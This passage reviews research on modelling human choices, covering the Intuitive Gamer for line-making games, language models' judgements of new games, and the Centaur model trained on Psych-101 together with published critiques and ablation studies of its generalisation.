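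Collins and colleagues also tried predicting the judgments without simulating any play, using a linear model with a few yes-or-no inputs describing the rules, such as whether diagonal rows count. They fitted the model to people's judgments of 70% of the games and tested it on the rest, where its $R^2$ was only 0.33. A more flexible model might have done better. The study did not test a neural network trained on human moves, so it does not show how well imitation learning would do on new boards.

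302 people played each other in 40 of the new games and tic-tac-toe, one round per game. Across 9,892 moves, the Intuitive Gamer assigned people's moves about 1.7 times as much probability as the Expert Gamer and about twice as much as random play. When the researchers modeled the moves in each game as a mixture of these three models, the Intuitive Gamer had the largest share in 37 of the 41 games. Late in a game, when fewer moves are left to consider, looking further ahead predicted people's moves about as well as the Intuitive Gamer did.

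The Intuitive Gamer was less accurate in tic-tac-toe, which most people already knew, and in some games where completing a row loses. The goal in games of this kind is usually to make a row, so people may need to think more about what counts as progress when they have to avoid one.

A separate group of 314 people watched recordings of these games and marked where the next player should move. The Intuitive Gamer's predictions were again the closest to their answers, but random play was closer than the Expert Gamer, which often concentrated on a few strong moves that beginners would not think of. Similarly, Nash equilibrium gave no probability to many of the choices people made in the number games.

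The Intuitive Gamer's rules of thumb apply only to games about making lines. Chess would need different ones, and so would Manning and Horton's number games. The researchers who built the Intuitive Gamer based its rules on earlier studies of similar games and their own experience as players, so the model did use knowledge of how people play, even though they did not fit it to the new games. It is also unclear how far ahead people look in games less like the ones they know.

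### Language models as judges of new games

A language model can read the rules of any game, so it does not need separate heuristics for each kind of game. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked several models to judge the same 121 games, 20 times each. Models that answered immediately gave judgments closer to each other's than to people's. Models trained to reason at length before answering were closer to people, and the best came close to the limit set by people's disagreement with each other.

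But better reasoning did not always make a model more like people. From GPT-4 to o1 and then o3, OpenAI's models came closer both to people's judgments and to the correct payoffs. GPT-5 came even closer to the correct payoffs, but its judgments were less like people's. The $R^2$ with the correct payoffs was 0.62 for people, 0.71 for o3 and 0.82 for GPT-5.

Instructions did not easily remove the difference. Collins and colleagues could get o3 to judge games more like an optimal player, but they found it harder to get GPT-5 to judge them like a beginner. This could be a problem for Manning and Horton's method, which depends on a language model limiting its reasoning to the number of steps in the prompt. However, the models in this study judged whole games and did not predict individual moves, so the results are only indirect evidence about how well a newer model would play the part of a level-2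 thinker.

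## A language model trained on many psychology experiments

The imitation models in earlier sections mostly failed in situations unlike any in their recordings, which usually came from one kind of task. One remedy is to record people in so many tasks that few new ones are unfamiliar. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried this with data from 160 psychology experiments. Their model, Centaur, is a language model trained further on people's choices in those experiments. Manning and Horton instead left the language model unchanged and steered it with theory-based prompts. Centaur is the strongest case so far that enough varied data can replace a theory.

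### Ten million choices written out as text

The dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. The researchers wrote out each person's session in English, including the instructions, what the person saw, which keys they pressed and what happened next. In a gambling task, for example, one line records that the participant pressed C and lost 8 points. The shared format lets one model learn from gambling, memory and sorting tasks together, but it excludes experiments that text can't describe. Psych-101 also includes choices13k, the dataset of online gambling choices. Networks trained on that dataset predicted laboratory choices poorly.

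The researchers started from Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 70 billion parameters and had already learned from a vast amount of text. They left its weights fixed and added small trainable matrices to each layer, a technique called low-rank adaptation. A layer that used to turn its input $X$ into $XW$ now computes

$$Y = XW + \alpha\, X L_1 L_2$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition, $L_1$ has only eight columns and $L_2$ only eight rows. If $W$ has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers, while the two added matrices contain 128,000. Over the whole model, the additions amounted to 0.15% of the original parameters. Training took one pass through the data, about five days on a single graphics processor, and scored the model only on the words that recorded people's responses.

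The measure of fit is cross-entropy loss, as in the cooking game. A loss of 0.44 means that the model typically gave a probability of 64% to the choices people made.

### Four tests of generalization

The table lists the tests in order of difficulty. Losses are comparable only within a row, because the tasks offer different numbers of options.

| Test | Responses | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
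|---|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 992,867 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 9,702 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New task structure | 510,154 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New kind of task | 99,204 | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

For the first test, the researchers held back the data from 10% of the participants in each experiment. They compared Centaur with 14 established cognitive models, including prospect theory and several models of learning from rewards, each applied to the experiments it was designed for. Centaur predicted better in all but one experiment. It typically gave a probability of 64% to the choice a participant made, compared with 57% for the cognitive models.

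Part of that margin comes from how the models were compared. Each cognitive model used one set of parameter values for everybody, while Centaur could adjust to a person's earlier choices. Even after someone has picked the safe option 50 times, prospect theory fitted this way still predicts average caution. Psychologists normally fit these models to each person separately, and *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that using shared values puts the cognitive models at a disadvantage. A fairer comparison would use cognitive models that update their parameters during the session, as Fisac and colleagues' drone did with $\beta$.

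The second test used the two-step task, in which a player chooses a spaceship, lands on one of two planets and asks an alien for treasure. A player can repeat choices that led to treasure, or plan using what they know about where the ships go. The cognitive model mixes these two strategies. Its parameters came from a spaceship experiment, but it was tested on a version about magic carpets that was not in Psych-101. The model does not take the story as input, so the change could worsen its predictions only if it made people play differently. Apart from the shared parameters, the cognitive model had a reasonable chance to transfer, but it lost to the language model by 0.10.

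But the test was also easy for Centaur, since only the words had changed. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of the two-step task without training them on it. Some of these models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. So a capable language model may not need training on millions of recorded choices to fit people's choices in this task.

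The third test, Maggie's farm, adds a third option to the horizon task, in which people choose repeatedly between two options with unknown payouts. The cognitive model did little better on Maggie's farm than guessing, which would score $\ln 3$, or 1.10. Binz and colleagues had taken the model's parameters from the horizon task, the most similar experiment in the training data.

That is a poor test of the theory. Models of this kind usually turn expected payouts into choice probabilities with the Boltzmann formula, and the right $\beta$ depends on the units. Suppose people choose the better of two options 73% of the time when it is worth 10 points more, so $\beta$ is 0.1 per point. If payouts in the new game are a tenth as large, the equivalent advantage is 1 point, and the same $\beta$ predicts 52%. A mismatch like this could explain a score near chance even if people reasoned identically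 in both games. Centaur was trained on many such games, some with two options and some with more than three, so a game with three fell between cases in its training data. Researchers could make the comparison fair by fitting the cognitive model to all of those games, with the payouts converted to a common scale.

The last test used logic questions based on the American law school admission test. Psych-101 contains problems about probability and cause, but the researchers had deliberately left out logical reasoning. Centaur again improved on Llama. The researchers included no cognitive model because they saw no way to build one that could learn anything useful from the other experiments. A language model has the advantage that it can at least attempt any written task, but the hardest test therefore compares only one language model with another. Six further kinds of experiment, including moral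 dilemmas and economic games, also compared only language models. Centaur did well on these, while Llama and smaller models were less consistent.

### What Llama may already have read

The carpet, farm and logic studies came out between 2020 and 2022, and Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, so Llama's training text could have included the papers, including their descriptions of how people behave in each task. It is unlikely to have included the session transcripts that Centaur was given, because Binz and colleagues wrote those themselves.

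Comparing Centaur with Llama removes some of this doubt, since both were pretrained on the same text. However, training on Psych-101 may have helped Centaur use that text, and the cognitive models were not trained on text at all. For a truly new environment, there would be no published paper in the training data. Manning and Horton avoided most of the problem by inventing their games, and Centaur could be tested the same way.

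### Tasks pushed beyond their usual range

*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human thought, so simple changes to a task make it behave very implausibly. According to ArnoldIT's *The Human Mind in Software It Is Alive* (2025), Centaur recalled up to 256 digits in a short-term memory test by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues. People usually recall about seven. Science (2025) reported that critics also found Centaur's reaction times to be superhuman.

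Psych-101 includes digit-span experiments, so Centaur's training data included people forgetting digits. But experimenters have no reason to give people hundreds of digits, and the list remains in the model's input, where the model can easily copy it. Centaur's failure on such long lists matters even though nobody uses them, because predicting behavior in a new environment requires knowing what happens outside the recorded range. A theory that limits memory to about seven items predicts that people will fail at 20 digits and at 256, without data from either.

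Critics also distinguish predicting a person's next choice from producing a whole session. Suppose someone plays the left slot machine 50 times and then the right one 50 times. Predicting that each choice will repeat the last is correct for 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but a simulation that follows this rule never switches machines. A planner that looks many steps ahead has this problem because it must feed the model's predictions back into the model.

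Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, playing the horizon task alone, earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored about as much as they did. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not reproduce the task's main effect, which is that people explore more when they have more choices left. The two teams used different measures, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they are hard to reconcile. In another task, where the better machine changed halfway through, some simulated players never switched. Namazova and colleagues compared them with an artificial learner, not with people, though people do switch in such tasks.

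Their third test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Centaur had not trained on. In it, people sort cards by a hidden rule, such as color, and have to notice when the rule changes. A cognitive model with four parameters predicted people's choices better than Centaur did, and also behaved more like them when playing alone. This time the theory had the advantage, because the researchers had fitted its parameters to 80% of the 375 people who took the test and scored it on the rest, while Centaur had no data from the test. The result shows that a good theory fitted to a little data from a task can predict people better than a model trained on many other experiments, but not that the theory would work on a new task without such data.

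### Good scores without instructions

A different criticism is that Centaur ignores the task and relies on patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could beat cognitive models even without a task description, and that without the earlier choices, it did worse than those models in other tasks.

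Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks in which Centaur had done best and changed its input in three ways. With the instructions removed, Centaur still predicted better than the cognitive models in all four tasks. With only the sequence of keys pressed, it did so in two. With the instructions replaced by an order to answer J every time, it did so in all four. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. But it did worse in every case than with the original text, which they acknowledge is a sign that it remains sensitive to context.

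The test with the false order is less damaging than it looks. Centaur had to predict what people did, and the rest of the transcript showed them pressing other keys, so a good forecaster would conclude that they were not following the order. The test with missing instructions is more relevant to a new environment, because the model has only a description of the task before anyone has acted there.

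Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran the most thorough test of the shortcut explanation. They trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and removed information from the input step by step in 27 experiments. To compare experiments, they calculated the share of a model's advantage over guessing that survived:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{loss after removal}}{\ln k - \text{original loss}}$$

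Here $k$ is the number of options. With two options, guessing has a loss of 0.693. If removing the instructions raises a model's loss from 0.493 to 0.525, then $R$ is 0.84.

The average without instructions was the same. When vague phrases such as "some points" also replaced what people saw and the outcomes they received, $R$ fell to −0.12, which is worse than guessing. With only the earlier choices left, it was −0.26. So these models did depend on the content of the task, and the earlier results from four tasks don't hold in general.

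Scores below chance also suggest that the altered text, which was unlike anything in the training data, disrupted the models' predictions. A model trained only on sequences of choices might do much better than −0.26, so the experiment doesn't show how much of people's behavior such a sequence could predict. It also doesn't resolve the doubt about instructions, which the models hardly needed because the rest of the session revealed the task.

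### Reading computer code

*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, July 2026) tested Centaur on tasks much further from its training data. The paper collected nine published studies in which people read short pieces of code and worked out what the code would print, looked for errors or rated how readable it was.

Centaur's average loss was 1.63 and Llama's was 1.85, so Centaur typically gave people's answers about 25% more probability. Centaur did significantly better in seven of the nine studies, showed no clear difference in one, and did slightly worse in one about code patterns known to mislead readers. The overall effect was small (0.17 standard deviations). Almost half the answers came from one study that asked only for readability ratings, so the average is less informative about how people work out what code does.

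The researchers then removed the code, the task description or the person's earlier answers from the input. Without the earlier answers, Centaur's lead over Llama grew to 0.43 standard deviations. This counts against the idea that Centaur depends on sequences of choices, and it is encouraging for predicting people in places where nobody has acted yet. But Centaur also had a large lead when the input contained no information. Lehmen and colleagues attribute this to its training on psychology experiments, most of which required single-character answers, so Centaur had learned to expect them. Some of the transfer is therefore knowledge of how experiments record answers, not of how people read code. The study included no cognitive model either.

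### Familiar tasks or knowledge about people

The Centaur team has since assembled a larger dataset, Psych-201, with 208,021 participants and 25.9 million responses. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used it in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* to test Centaur on experiments outside its training set. Centaur predicted people better than the same model did before training on Psych-101, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.10. The improvement therefore extends beyond the original tests, which is the team's most direct answer to doubts about generalization, but it is again measured only relative to another language model.

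The main finding is that training a language model to follow instructions or reason correctly made it worse at predicting people, which is a reason for caution when using an ordinary chatbot as a human model. In the Qwen family, the decline was larger in newer generations. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality or education helped little, so a modeler can't count on a description of the local population to make up for missing local data.

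Oh and Gobet's smaller models help separate the effect of training on an experiment from that of general knowledge. For new participants in familiar experiments, model size hardly mattered, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their copy of Centaur when given enough added parameters. On 18 new experiments from Psych-201, larger models were clearly better. Only three of the 14 models beat the best language model with no training on psychology data on these new experiments, although all 14 had beaten it on familiar ones. Much of the ability to predict choices in a new task therefore seems to come from the original language model's broad knowledge of the world, and less from the recorded choices.

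Centaur's largest wins came on tasks similar to those in its training data, and in the comparison with the widest margin, Maggie's farm, the theory had little chance to do well. Training on human choices also helps on less similar tasks, so the model has learned something that applies beyond familiar ones, but the gains are small and partly reflect the format of the answers. It is not known whether training on a wider variety of experiments would increase these gains. When Oh and Gobet trained on smaller portions of Psych-101, they kept all 160 experiments and reduced only the number of participants. Each doubling of the data helped less than the one before, which suggests that more people doing the same tasks would add little. A direct test of the argument for varied data would be to train on 20, 40, 80 and 160 experiments while holding the number of choices constant. The test would be stronger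 if its tasks were unlike any in the training data and the cognitive models could learn from the same experiments.
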